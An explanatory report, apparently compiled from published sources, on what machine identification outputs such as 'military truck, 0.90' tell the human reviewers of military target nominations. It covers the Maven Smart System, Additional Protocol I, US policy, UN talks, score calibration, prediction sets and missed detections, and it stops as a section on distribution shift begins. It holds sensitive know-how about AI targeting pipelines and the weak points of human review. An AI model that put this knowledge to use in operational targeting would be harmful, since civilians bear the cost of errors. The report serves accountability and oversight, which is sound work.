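# What machine identification outputs must tell the people who decide on military targets

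## What a target nomination is and what the human reviewer must decide

A target nomination is a proposal that an armed force consider attacking a particular object or person. Intelligence staffs long compiled these proposals by hand from photographs, intercepted signals and agents' reports. Software now does part of that work by searching drone video, satellite images and other data, attaching labels such as "military truck" to what it finds, and passing the results to people. This labelling is called machine identification. The reviewer is the analyst, officer or commander who accepts, rejects or questions the resulting nomination.

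Commanders who use the software describe the human role as decisive. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, wrote in a March 2026 post that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He also credited AI tools with cutting processes that took hours or days to seconds. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the post at the start of a study of military decision software. Both statements can be true of a person who sees a label, has a few seconds and presses a button. Whether that person has made a judgment depends largely on what information the screen showed.

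### From sensor to approval

Suppose a nomination reads "military truck, 0.90". A drone filmed a road at the edge of a town, and an object detector processed the video frame by frame. The detector is a computer-vision model trained on many images in which people had marked and named the objects. It drew a box around one vehicle, picked "military truck" from its fixed list of classes and attached a confidence score of 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. Operators normally set a threshold, and the software hides every detection that scores below it. If a vehicle's type is not on the list, the detector labels it as something it resembles or draws no box.

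In the next step, fusion, software or an analyst combines the detection with other data, such as a radar track of the same vehicle, a radio signal from the same spot, or an old report that describes the nearby compound as a depot. Fusion can expose a mistake, for instance when the radar track shows the vehicle stopping at every shop in town. It can also create unwarranted confidence. If the depot report was based on an earlier detection by the same software, it adds very little support for the new one.

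If the fused picture still seems to show a target, an analyst nominates it. Under US joint targeting doctrine, the nomination then goes through two separate checks. In vetting, intelligence agencies examine whether the information behind the nomination is accurate. In validation, the commander's staff examines whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Nominations that pass go on a target list. Planners rank the targets and match them with aircraft or missiles, and a commander with the necessary authority approves the strike. When a target appears during operations and may soon leave, staffs do the same checks in much less time.

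Several people handle the label along this route. The analyst who first saw the box could replay the video, but the commander at the end may see only one line on a list, possibly without the 0.90 score.

### The Maven Smart System

The best public account of such a process concerns the Maven Smart System, the US military's main software platform for intelligence and targeting. The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. The data company Palantir is the main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on Palantir documents, public demonstrations and interviews. It reports that the United States used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. By September 2026 more than 100,000 personnel used the system, according to *More than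 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

The user sees a map that draws on many data feeds, including drone video, several kinds of radar, signals intelligence and documents. Central Command's version drew on 179 distinct sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search the live video and satellite feeds and put a yellow box around each potential target they find. A user can confirm or correct the label, which CSIS calls human validation. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user then selects the boxed target, and the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike, and watches the result on the same screen. The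 map also shows the positions of friendly forces and information about civilian populations in the region.

The most valuable feature for a reviewer is probably the ease of switching between sensors, because a second sensor gives an independent check on a label. CSIS quotes Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, as saying that staff previously spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. The comparisons of time, distance and fuel all concern how to strike. CSIS does not mention a confidence score or any display of the evidence behind a yellow box. Much of this description comes from staged demonstrations and a contractor's documents, and the screens on classified networks may show more.

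Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, also help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action, according to Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. He said the models can take in thousands of computer-vision detections and find patterns across time. Users can ask the system questions in ordinary language and upload documents for it to analyze. An answer such as "military trucks have gathered here on four nights" is easy to read but harder to check because it depends on four separate detections. If each has a 0.90 chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.66. A reviewer who sees only the answer cannot work out this probability.

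The model that generates the answers can also change without any visible change to the interface. Anthropic's Claude still powered these functions when CSIS described them, but a contract dispute in 2026 had made its continued use uncertain. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, which obliges vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon products. CSIS could not establish which company's model would replace it. What users have learned about how one model behaves may not apply to the next.

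CSIS concludes that the system can speed up targeting decisions without loss of rigour or quality of judgment. Its main evidence is an exercise series in 2023–2024, in which about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That is a large gain in output per person, but the comparison doesn't include how many nominations were wrong or how many of those the reviewers caught. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reported that critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may outpace human checking. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, analysed early military use of AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm.

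### What "military truck, 0.90" leaves open

Even if the label is correct and the vehicle is an army truck, the reviewer must still answer three questions, and the pixels that the detector scored don't contain the answers.

- **Present use.** Armies use trucks as ambulances, and the law protects medical transport even when it belongs to the enemy's army. Armies also sell old trucks to farmers, and they leave wrecks by the roadside.
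- **Civilians nearby.** A detector of vehicles gives no count of the people in the house beside the road. A detector of people still misses those indoors.
- **Military advantage.** A truck that carries shells to the front matters more than an empty one parked far behind it. The difference lies in the course of the campaign, which the camera cannot film.

The human reviewer must use contextual judgment to assess what the identified thing is being used for, who is near it, and whether attacking it is lawful and right.

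How much the reviewer must decide beyond the label depends on the kind of object. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) classes tanks, missiles, military radars and warships as military objectives by nature. Other things become military objectives only through their use, purpose or location. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then goes back to carrying civilians. The label "Bus, 0.99" could be accurate in both periods, but it would not show when the bus was a lawful target. A military truck is closer to a tank than to a bus, so its label is more informative, but it is still not enough because the truck could be an ambulance or a wreck.

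### What the law requires of the reviewer

The main treaty text is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if, by its nature, location, purpose or use, it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Because the second condition depends on circumstances at the time of attack, a label that was correct last week is not enough to show that the condition is met.

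Under the precautions in Article 57, those who plan or decide upon an attack must do "everything feasible to verify" that the objectives are neither civilians nor civilian objects, do not have special protection, and are military objectives in the sense of Article 52. They must refrain from any attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one. Because this duty continues after approval, a reviewer needs to hear about new information after signing off.

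Under Article 50, anyone who is in doubt whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Under Article 52, if there is doubt whether an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. This second presumption covers only objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, and the software's label is supposed to establish whether the truck is one of them. If the label wrongly identifies a delivery lorry as a military vehicle and a reviewer relies on it, the reviewer will not apply the presumption that should have protected the lorry.

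None of these articles contains a number. States have argued about how much doubt is enough, but neither Britain nor the United States turned the standard into a percentage. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the presumption about persons applies only where substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information. The United States has signed but not ratified the Protocol, but its Defense Department's Law of War Manual, as revised in July 2023, directs commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available indicates otherwise.

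A commander may adopt a minimum score for strikes, such as 0.95, as policy, and this would make practice more uniform and easier to audit. It is not a correct reading of the law, however, because the score concerns only what an object looks like, while the legal doubt also concerns what it is doing, and because what is "feasible" depends on circumstances. If a drone can circle for ten more minutes at no risk, a commander who strikes at 0.95 without using those minutes has probably not done everything feasible. If a truck is about to open fire on a patrol, relying on a score of 0.80 and a glance at the video may be all that anyone could have done. A score of 0.90 means that nine in ten such labels are right only if the scores are calibrated, that is, if they match actual results. Even then, one in ten objects labeled as trucks at that score is something else.

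### What policy requires of the interface

Treaty law regulates attacks but not the display a reviewer uses. Policy texts come closer to regulating the display. The January 2023 edition of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A screen that reads "military truck, 0.90" beside a green status light could arguably meet all of these requirements without showing the reviewer what the label is based on.

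The directive's reach is also uncertain. Its semi-autonomous category includes weapons that cue potential targets to a human operator, but a planning platform separate from any weapon fits less easily. Tan (2026) argued in July, in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, that the definitions need an update. The same month, the Arms Control Association reported progress in Congress in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), though a committee vote does not make law.

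The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of states have endorsed, covers military AI in general, including target nomination software. Its signatories agree, without legal obligation, that people who use or approve the use of these systems should have enough training to understand their limits, make judgments informed by context, and reduce the risk of automation bias. They also agree that data sources and design procedures should be transparent to, and auditable by, their own defence personnel. The declaration focuses on training and documentation and does not specify what a reviewer should see when making a decision.

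The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) has worked on the subject at the United Nations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text*, included "context-appropriate human judgement and control", measures against automation bias, and "understandable human-machine interfaces". The ICRC urged states to keep a paragraph in the group's July 2026 draft report that required the systems to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

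The text then changed quickly. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft dated 3 September 2026, one day before the group adopted its final report by consensus. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria regretted that important paragraphs had been removed and that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations' machine-made transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, told the same meeting that the adopted text requires control and human judgement and that people must be able to understand the systems' use and anticipated effects. His summary mentions neither interfaces nor automation bias. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey stated its view that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard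 beyond existing law. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found the report narrower than the group's real progress but still a sufficient basis for a treaty.

No treaty talks followed. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the review conference in November agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", after Russia refused the word "negotiate". *Killer robots* (Foulkes, 2026) also reports that the talks ended without binding rules.

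Even if the adopted definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems were binding, it might not have covered the nomination of the truck. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by the lawyer Aurel Sari, examines this definition. It covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator, so a nomination that waits for a person's approval seems to fall outside it. But Sari points out that the definition depends on capability and on components "operating together", so sensors and analytical software might count as parts of an autonomous weapon because they could feed data to one. States have not settled whether they do.

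### A working test of meaningful review

These texts require judgment but give no way to tell whether it took place. A usable test of meaningful review is whether reviewers reject wrong nominations and accept right ones, for reasons they can check. A nomination can be wrong even when its label is correct, as when a vehicle labelled "truck" is a truck used as an ambulance.

The approval rate is the easiest figure for an armed force to report, but it is not enough to answer the question. The table shows five invented review teams, each with 1,000 nominations.

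| How the team reviews | Right / wrong nominations received | Right ones approved | Wrong ones approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examines each one | 900 / 100 | 880 | 20 | 90% |
| Rejects every tenth one unread | 900 / 100 | 810 | 90 | 90% |
| Approves everything | 900 / 100 | 900 | 100 | 100% |
| Rejects half at random after a publicised error | 900 / 100 | 450 | 50 | 50% |
| Examines each one, with better software | 990 / 10 | 968 | 2 | 97% |

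The team that examines each nomination and the team that rejects every tenth one unread have the same approval rate, but the first stops 80 of the 100 wrong nominations and the second stops 10. The team that rejects at random looks the strictest of all, but its decisions are unrelated to the facts. The team with better software is exactly as good at telling right nominations from wrong ones as the careful team in the top row, but it approves 97 percent, which a critic might mistake for rubber-stamping.

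If p is the share of nominations that are right, a the share of right ones that reviewers accept, and r the share of wrong ones that they reject, then the approval rate is p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − r). A published approval rate is therefore not enough to work out p, a and r. The sum a + r − 1 is more informative. It is 0 for any team whose decisions do not depend on whether the nomination is right, and 1 for a team that accepts every right nomination and rejects every wrong one. Both careful teams score about 0.78, and the other three score 0. To calculate it, an armed force must know which nominations were wrong, which is easy in an exercise but hard in a war.

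The last part of the test requires reasons that reviewers can check, because an officer could otherwise pass without exercising judgment. Suppose an officer rejects every nomination that the software scores below 0.85 and approves the rest. If low scores do go with errors, the officer's result on the test will be well above 0. But a line of code could do the same, and the officer will approve every wrong identification that has a high score. A checkable reason rests on evidence that could have contradicted the score, such as the radar track, a second look at the video, the date of the image, or a call to a unit that can see the road.

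Reviewers can fail the test by relying on the machine too much or too little. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. The more obvious form is acting on a wrong output, such as a yellow box around a delivery lorry, but a person may also overlook something because the software did not flag it. Someone who assumes that an image without boxes around people contains no people puts nearby civilians at risk. Algorithm aversion is relying on the output less than its accuracy warrants, often after seeing the machine err. The team that rejects half its nominations, for example, stops some bad strikes by luck, but it also lets real threats go and may push its commanders back to older methods that make more mistakes.

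Whether either term applies depends on how accurate the software is. Approving every nomination would not be bias if the software were always right, and scepticism that looks excessive in good weather may be justified in fog. Nobody can say whether a reviewer trusts "military truck, 0.90" too much or too little without knowing how often such labels are right.

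## What a confidence score means

Unless a confidence score is calibrated, it does not measure how often labels with that score are right, even if it appears to. The way the software calculates the score does not ensure that it is calibrated.

### How the software arrives at 0.90

The simplest case is a classifier, a model that takes in an image and picks one label from a fixed list. For each label the network computes a logit, a raw number that can be any size, positive or negative. A function called softmax converts the logits into positive scores that add up to 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results. Suppose the list has three labels and the logits for one image are 4.0 for military truck, 1.5 for civilian lorry and 0.6 for bus. The powers are 54.6, 4.5 and 1.8, their sum is 60.9, and the scores are 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03.

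The scores add up to 1 because the formula makes them, even for a photograph of a tractor, which is not on the list. Training doesn't turn them into reliable probabilities either. It reduces a penalty that shrinks as the score of the correct label approaches 1. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) notes that a network which already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still lower the penalty by pushing its scores higher. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes, one network's test error fell from 29 to 27 percent in this phase of training, but the penalty on the test images rose because the scores became less reliable as probabilities.

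An object detector, such as the one that drew the box around the truck, must also find the object. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual calculation. For each box, the model outputs an objectness score (whether the box contains any object) and a probability for each class. The confidence score is the objectness multiplied by the class probability, so an objectness of 0.95 and a class probability of 0.95 give a confidence score of about 0.90. When two boxes overlap heavily, the software deletes the one with the lower score, then discards any boxes below the threshold. Zouzou and colleagues warn that the confidence score often over- or understates the true uncertainty and carries no statistical guarantee.

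Most detectors also score each class independently, according to *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), so the scores for one box don't have to add up to 1. The same vehicle could score 0.90 as a military truck and 0.70 as a civilian lorry, and a screen that shows only the top label would leave out the civilian one.

Overconfidence is common but not universal. In *Post-hoc Uncertainty Quantification for DL*, Skurikhin, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) at Los Alamos National Laboratory compared ten models on aerial and satellite images of 45 kinds of scene, such as harbours and storage tanks. The two models with the newer transformer design had smaller calibration errors than the others, and pretraining on a large general set of photographs improved every model. Because the images were classified as whole scenes, the study gives little evidence about single vehicles such as trucks,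 and an armed force has to measure the calibration of its own detector.

### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if, among all the labels with a given score, the share that is correct equals the score. Guo and colleagues write this as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1,

where Ŷ is the label that the model outputs, Y is the true label and P̂ is the score. The definition concerns groups of labels. A single vehicle either is a military truck or isn't, so a score of 0.90 is off by 0.10 or by 0.90, and no single nomination can confirm or refute it.

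A reliability diagram plots the score on the horizontal axis and the share of labels that turned out correct on the vertical axis. Few labels have exactly the same score, so analysts sort them into bins, such as ten of equal width, and plot one point for each. The points of a calibrated model lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. To check "military truck, 0.90", a reader looks up the share correct at 0.90, which might be 0.70. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, adds error bars to such a plot because a bin with few labels gives an unreliable estimate.

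Expected calibration error (ECE) compresses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of labels in bin b, N is the total number of labels, acc(b) is the share of labels in the bin that are correct, and conf(b) is their average score. Suppose a detector has labelled 1,000 objects "military truck", using only three different scores.

| Score | Detections | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of all detections |
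|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 200 | 140 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.04 |
| 0.60 | 300 | 180 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 × 0.3 = 0.00 |
| 0.30 | 500 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.04 + 0.00 + 0.05 = 0.09. Detections scored 0.90 are correct only 70% of the time, but a reviewer who sees only the ECE might read 0.90 as about 0.81. The ECE is an average over all detections, and the high-scoring ones, which are the most likely to become nominations, are the worst calibrated. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin and here equals 0.20.

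The threshold also affects calibration error. If operators hide everything below 0.85, the reviewer sees only the top row, where the ECE is 0.20. A figure that the developer calculated over all 1,000 detections doesn't describe what the reviewer sees. Picking the threshold that gives the lowest calibration error is also a mistake. In tests of four detectors, *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (2024) found that one standard measure would lead a user to a threshold near 1.0, which discards almost every detection.

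Even a gap of zero between confidence and accuracy can be misleading. Suppose half of the 300 detections scored 0.60 came from open country, where 120 of 150 were correct, and half from towns, where 60 of 150 were correct. Overall accuracy is exactly 0.60, but in the towns, where most of the civilians are, it is 0.40. Lane describes a reliability diagram that splits each bin into groups to show where such errors cancel out. Errors can also cancel out between classes, when well-founded labels for tanks offset poor ones for trucks, so a calibration figure for the whole system may not hold for trucks.

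The ECE also depends on what counts as a correct detection. The usual rule requires the predicted box and the true box to overlap by at least half, measured as the area they share divided by the area they cover together. *Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) shows that this rule works badly for people in infrared images from drones. If the true box is 4 pixels wide and 12 high, a predicted box of the same size that is off by two pixels sideways and one pixel vertically has an overlap of only 0.30, so the rule counts it as an error. On the paper's data, 83.8 percent of the matched detections that failed the rule passed an alternative measure based on distance. An error of two pixels doesn't matter to a reviewer who only wants to know whether a person is there, but it may matter a great deal to one who wants to know which of two adjacent doorways the person is standing in.

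### Calibration without discrimination

In the table, 420 of the 1,000 objects were military trucks, so the base rate is 0.42. A model that ignored the image and gave every object a score of 0.42 would have an ECE of zero, better than the detector's, because exactly 42 percent of its labels would be correct. But it would be useless, because its scores would give the reviewer no reason to look at one object before another.

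Lane explains the difference with a decomposition that applies to the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the score and the result, where a correct label counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better. It splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the calibration error, squared and averaged. Resolution measures how far the share correct at each score departs from the base rate, so it is large when the model sorts trucks from other things. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate. The constant model's reliability and resolution terms are both 0, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty term, 0.244. The detector's Brier score is 0.013 − 0.050 + 0.244 = 0.207, which makes it the better model despite its worse ECE. Calibration and accuracy need separate tests, because a buyer who asked only for calibration would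 choose the constant model, and one who asked only for accuracy would get a detector that sorts well but gives misleading scores.

### Correcting the scores

Bad calibration is often easy to repair. In temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommend, engineers divide every logit by one number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. They choose the T that gives the lowest penalty on labelled images that the network did not train on. Because networks tend to be overconfident, the best T is usually above 1, according to *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024). If T is 2, the logits 4.0, 1.5 and 0.6 become 2.0, 0.75 and 0.3, and the scores change from 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 to 0.68, 0.20 and 0.12. The order stays the same, so the label is still "military truck" and the accuracy doesn't change. In the 2017 tests the method cut the ECE of a 110-layer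 network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5 to 1.3 percent.

A single temperature can't correct every pattern of error. Many detectors convert each class's logit into a score separately, and in those detectors a temperature above 1 pulls all scores towards 0.5. For the detector in the table, a T of about 2.6 would lower 0.90 to the correct 0.70, but it would also raise 0.30 to 0.42, when the true share is 0.20. Isotonic regression avoids this by fitting a rising step function from scores to observed results, so that 0.90 becomes 0.70, 0.60 stays the same and 0.30 becomes 0.20. Zhang and Su cite work by Kuzucu and colleagues in which isotonic regression gave a calibration error more than 7 points lower on a standard benchmark than a detector with calibration built into its training. Both corrections assume that the labelled images resemble those the detector will be used on, and the corrected scores can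 become inaccurate again when conditions change.

Another approach is an ensemble, in which engineers train several models from different random starting points, run them all on the same image and average the scores. If five models score the truck at 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.20, the average is 0.70. If the armed force had used only the first model, the reviewer would have seen 0.98 and no sign that other models disagreed.

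Combining the outputs of several object detectors requires one rule for matching boxes that refer to the same object and another for handling models that found nothing. Suppose two models out of five find a vehicle and each scores it 0.90. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) divides the sum of the scores by all five models, which gives 0.36, so that objects found by few models score low. Another published method keeps the most confident prediction, which gives 0.90. A reviewer can't interpret either figure without knowing which rule produced it.

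The best evidence for ensembles comes from Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, who trained 420 models for eight classification tasks, four of them medical. Averaging the predictions of several models was among the most effective ways to improve calibration, and calibrating each model before averaging worked better than calibrating the average. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether ensembles are better calibrated than their members. Ensembles also require a lot of computation for a drone or a vehicle that must process video in real time, and models trained on the same images are likely to share the same gaps.

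### Prediction sets

A prediction set replaces the single label with a list of labels that should contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 95 percent. The usual method is split conformal prediction.

1. Engineers collect labelled images that the model did not train on, say 999 of them.
2. For each image they compute 1 minus the score that the model gave to the true label. A high value means that the model did badly on that image.
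3. They sort the 999 values from low to high and take the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of images and α is the error rate they accept. With n = 999 and α = 0.05 this is the 950th value. Suppose it is 0.94.
4. For a new image, the set includes every label for which 1 minus the score is at most 0.94, which means every label that scores at least 0.06.

With scores of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, the set is "military truck or civilian lorry" and excludes "bus", so the reviewer can check which of the two the vehicle is.

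The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) defines as a joint probability that stays the same when the order of the data changes. If the new image is exchangeable with the 999 others, its value is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls within the first 950 is at least 95 percent. The method attracts engineers who need guarantees because this reasoning doesn't require calibrated scores or any knowledge of how the data are distributed.

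The assumption is hard to meet in war. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that it often fails when people deploy models, because data drift over time or depend on one another. It would fail, for example, if an enemy started painting army trucks white, or if the 999 images were taken in summer and the model was used in snow.

The 95 percent is also an average over all cases, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) stresses. Sets could contain the true label for 99 percent of vehicles in the open and only 75 percent of those under trees, and the average would still be 95 percent if one-sixth of the vehicles were under trees. A set with only one label is not guaranteed to be right 95 percent of the time either. With 18 or fewer labelled images, the method has to return every possible label to produce a 95 percent set. This correctly reflects the lack of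 data, and it is likely to happen with rare equipment.

*Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives examples of what a reviewer might see. With a target of 90 percent, a clear aerial picture of a fire produced a set containing only "Fire". A picture of a traffic accident in unusual light produced a set containing both "Fire" and "TrafficCollision". The second set is less tidy than a single label, but an analyst would know from it what to look for.

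### A poor image or thin training data

Two nominations can have the same low score for reasons that call for different action. Sometimes the drone was too high or the air too hazy, and the pixels fit two types of vehicle about equally well. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. More training images would not remove it, but a lower pass or a second sensor might. A score can also be low when the picture is sharp but the training data contained few vehicles of this type. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limits in the model's training, and ten more minutes of video of the same vehicle may not change the score. More training data would help but can't arrive in time, so the decision needs a person who recognises the vehicle.

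*Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (2025) notes that expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't separate uncertainty caused by an ambiguous image from uncertainty caused by inadequate training data. A single score doesn't either. An ensemble of models can help. If five models all score a truck near 0.5, the image is probably ambiguous. If three give 0.8 and two give 0.05, the average is also 0.5, but the models have learned different things about this kind of vehicle, which suggests that the training data was not enough to identify it reliably.

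*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by the German sensor manufacturer HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes a scenario in which a submarine's periscope software detects a boat. The software scores it 28 percent "training ship", which the paper treats as a rather civilian class, and 20 percent "patrol boat", a military one. The boat is a whaler, but the classifier was trained only on the 20 most common classes in a database of fighting ships. The software warns the officer that the classification is inconclusive. The officer zooms in, recognises a harpoon at the bow and concludes that this is a fishing boat.

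The closer look helped because the officer knew what a harpoon was. A better image could not have led the classifier to the right answer, because "whaler" was not on its list. It was also lucky that the scores were low. Networks can give high scores to things unlike anything in their training data, and the officer would then have had no such warning. The scenario is an illustration by developers of such systems, not a trial with officers.

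### Reporting ignorance separately

Subjective logic, which the researcher Audun Jøsang proposed, keeps a lack of evidence apart from evidence on both sides. It describes an opinion about a statement, such as "this is a military truck", with three numbers that add up to 1: belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u). Here "uncertainty" means belief that the evidence hasn't committed either way, and *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs* (2007) says that one can read it as ignorance about the probability itself. A fourth number, the base rate (a), gives the probability in the absence of evidence. A user who needs a single probability can calculate it as

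E = b + u × a,

a formula that *Enhanced Position Verification for VANETs using Subjective Logic* (2017) applies to reports from road vehicles. Several quite different opinions give E = 0.90:

| Situation | b | d | u | a | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of evidence, nine parts in ten in favour | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Good evidence in favour, some ignorance left | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
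| No evidence about this vehicle, but nine in ten on this road are military trucks | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The last row is alarming because a system with no information about the vehicle could still give an ordinary score of 0.90.

The values b, d and u can be calculated from counts of evidence. With r observations in favour and s against, b = r / (r + s + W), d = s / (r + s + W) and u = W / (r + s + W), where W is a constant, commonly 2. Nine observations for and one against give b = 0.75, d = 0.08 and u = 0.17. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) notes that u falls as consistent evidence builds up or as independent sources are combined. Independence matters because, if the old report about the depot came from an earlier detection by the same software and the system counts the same ten observations twice,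 u drops from 0.17 to 0.09 although there is no new evidence.

The framework can also distinguish a lack of evidence, which is a reason to collect more data, from conflicting evidence, which is a reason to find out which source is wrong. *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* (2022) calls the first vacuity and the second dissonance.

*Ethical Human-AI Agent Interface Considerations* (Couch and Miller, 2025) proposes a cockpit display for combat identification, the decision whether another aircraft is friendly, neutral or hostile. The software in this design, from the US Air Force Institute of Technology, computes how strongly each sensor's signals count for and against each class, then combines the results. In one example, the overall belief is "enemy", but the display also shows that one sensor supports "neutral". The pilot can then decide which sensors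 to rely on or look for more information.

The strongest argument for the design is that a fused score would have hidden that conflict. But three numbers per class per sensor are a lot for a pilot to take in quickly, and Couch and Miller report no trial with pilots. *Pignistic Probability Transforms for Mixes of Low- and High-Probability Events* (2015) gives an older combat identification example based on a related theory. The operator's screen ends up showing three possible identities, because all three passed the threshold. This display reflects the weak evidence accurately, but it leaves most of the identification to the operator.

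### Missed objects and the chain to a lawful target

All these methods start from something the detector found. A person it missed has no box and so no score, and calibration measures computed only from the boxes do not count the omission. Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025), in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, point out that ordinary detectors give no probability that an area without boxes is really empty. A reviewer who wants to know whether civilians are near the truck needs that probability.

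In the worked example, a threshold of 0.85 adds to the problem by hiding 280 real trucks and leaving 140 on the screen. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) gives a method for choosing the threshold with a statistical guarantee that the software keeps at least as many boxes as there are objects. But the guarantee covers only the number of boxes, so a false box on a shed can make up for a missed person in the count.

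Riedlinger and colleagues built a different kind of detector, which estimates how many objects to expect in any region of the image. If the expected number is Λ, the probability that the region is empty is e to the power of −Λ. An expected 0.05 people in a courtyard therefore gives a probability of about 0.95 that nobody is there, counting only people a camera could see. In tests on street scenes, indoor robot data and drone images, they found that the probabilities for regions were well calibrated and that the detector's accuracy was comparable to that of standard detectors.

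The other thing that no score covers is everything the reviewer must infer after the label. Suppose the label is right with probability 0.9, and a truck with such a label is still in military use with probability 0.8, since some have become farm vehicles or wrecks. The probability that the object is a military truck in military use is

0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

More than a quarter of such nominations would fail before anyone had considered nearby civilians or military advantage. The two numbers can be multiplied because the 0.8 applies only to real military trucks. For the detector in the table, which is right only 70% of the time when it reports 0.90, the result is 0.70 × 0.8 = 0.56, so 44% of nominations would fail.

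The 0.8 probability that an army truck is still in military use has to come from knowledge of the area, such as how many trucks the local forces have sold or abandoned, and not from the detector. Often nobody has estimated it. The reviewer then sees 0.90 on the screen, has no second number to multiply it by, and can easily mistake it for the final probability. Even a perfect detector would raise that probability only from 0.72 to 0.80, whereas watching what the truck does for ten minutes could change the 0.8 itself.

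## How confidence scores hold up when conditions change

Engineers measure how often detections scored 0.90 are correct by testing the detector on labelled images from particular places, seasons and sensors. The armed force then uses the detector over other roads, in other weather and sometimes with another camera. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for any such difference between the data used to train and test the detector and the data it processes in use. Three kinds of shift can affect the score for the nominated truck.

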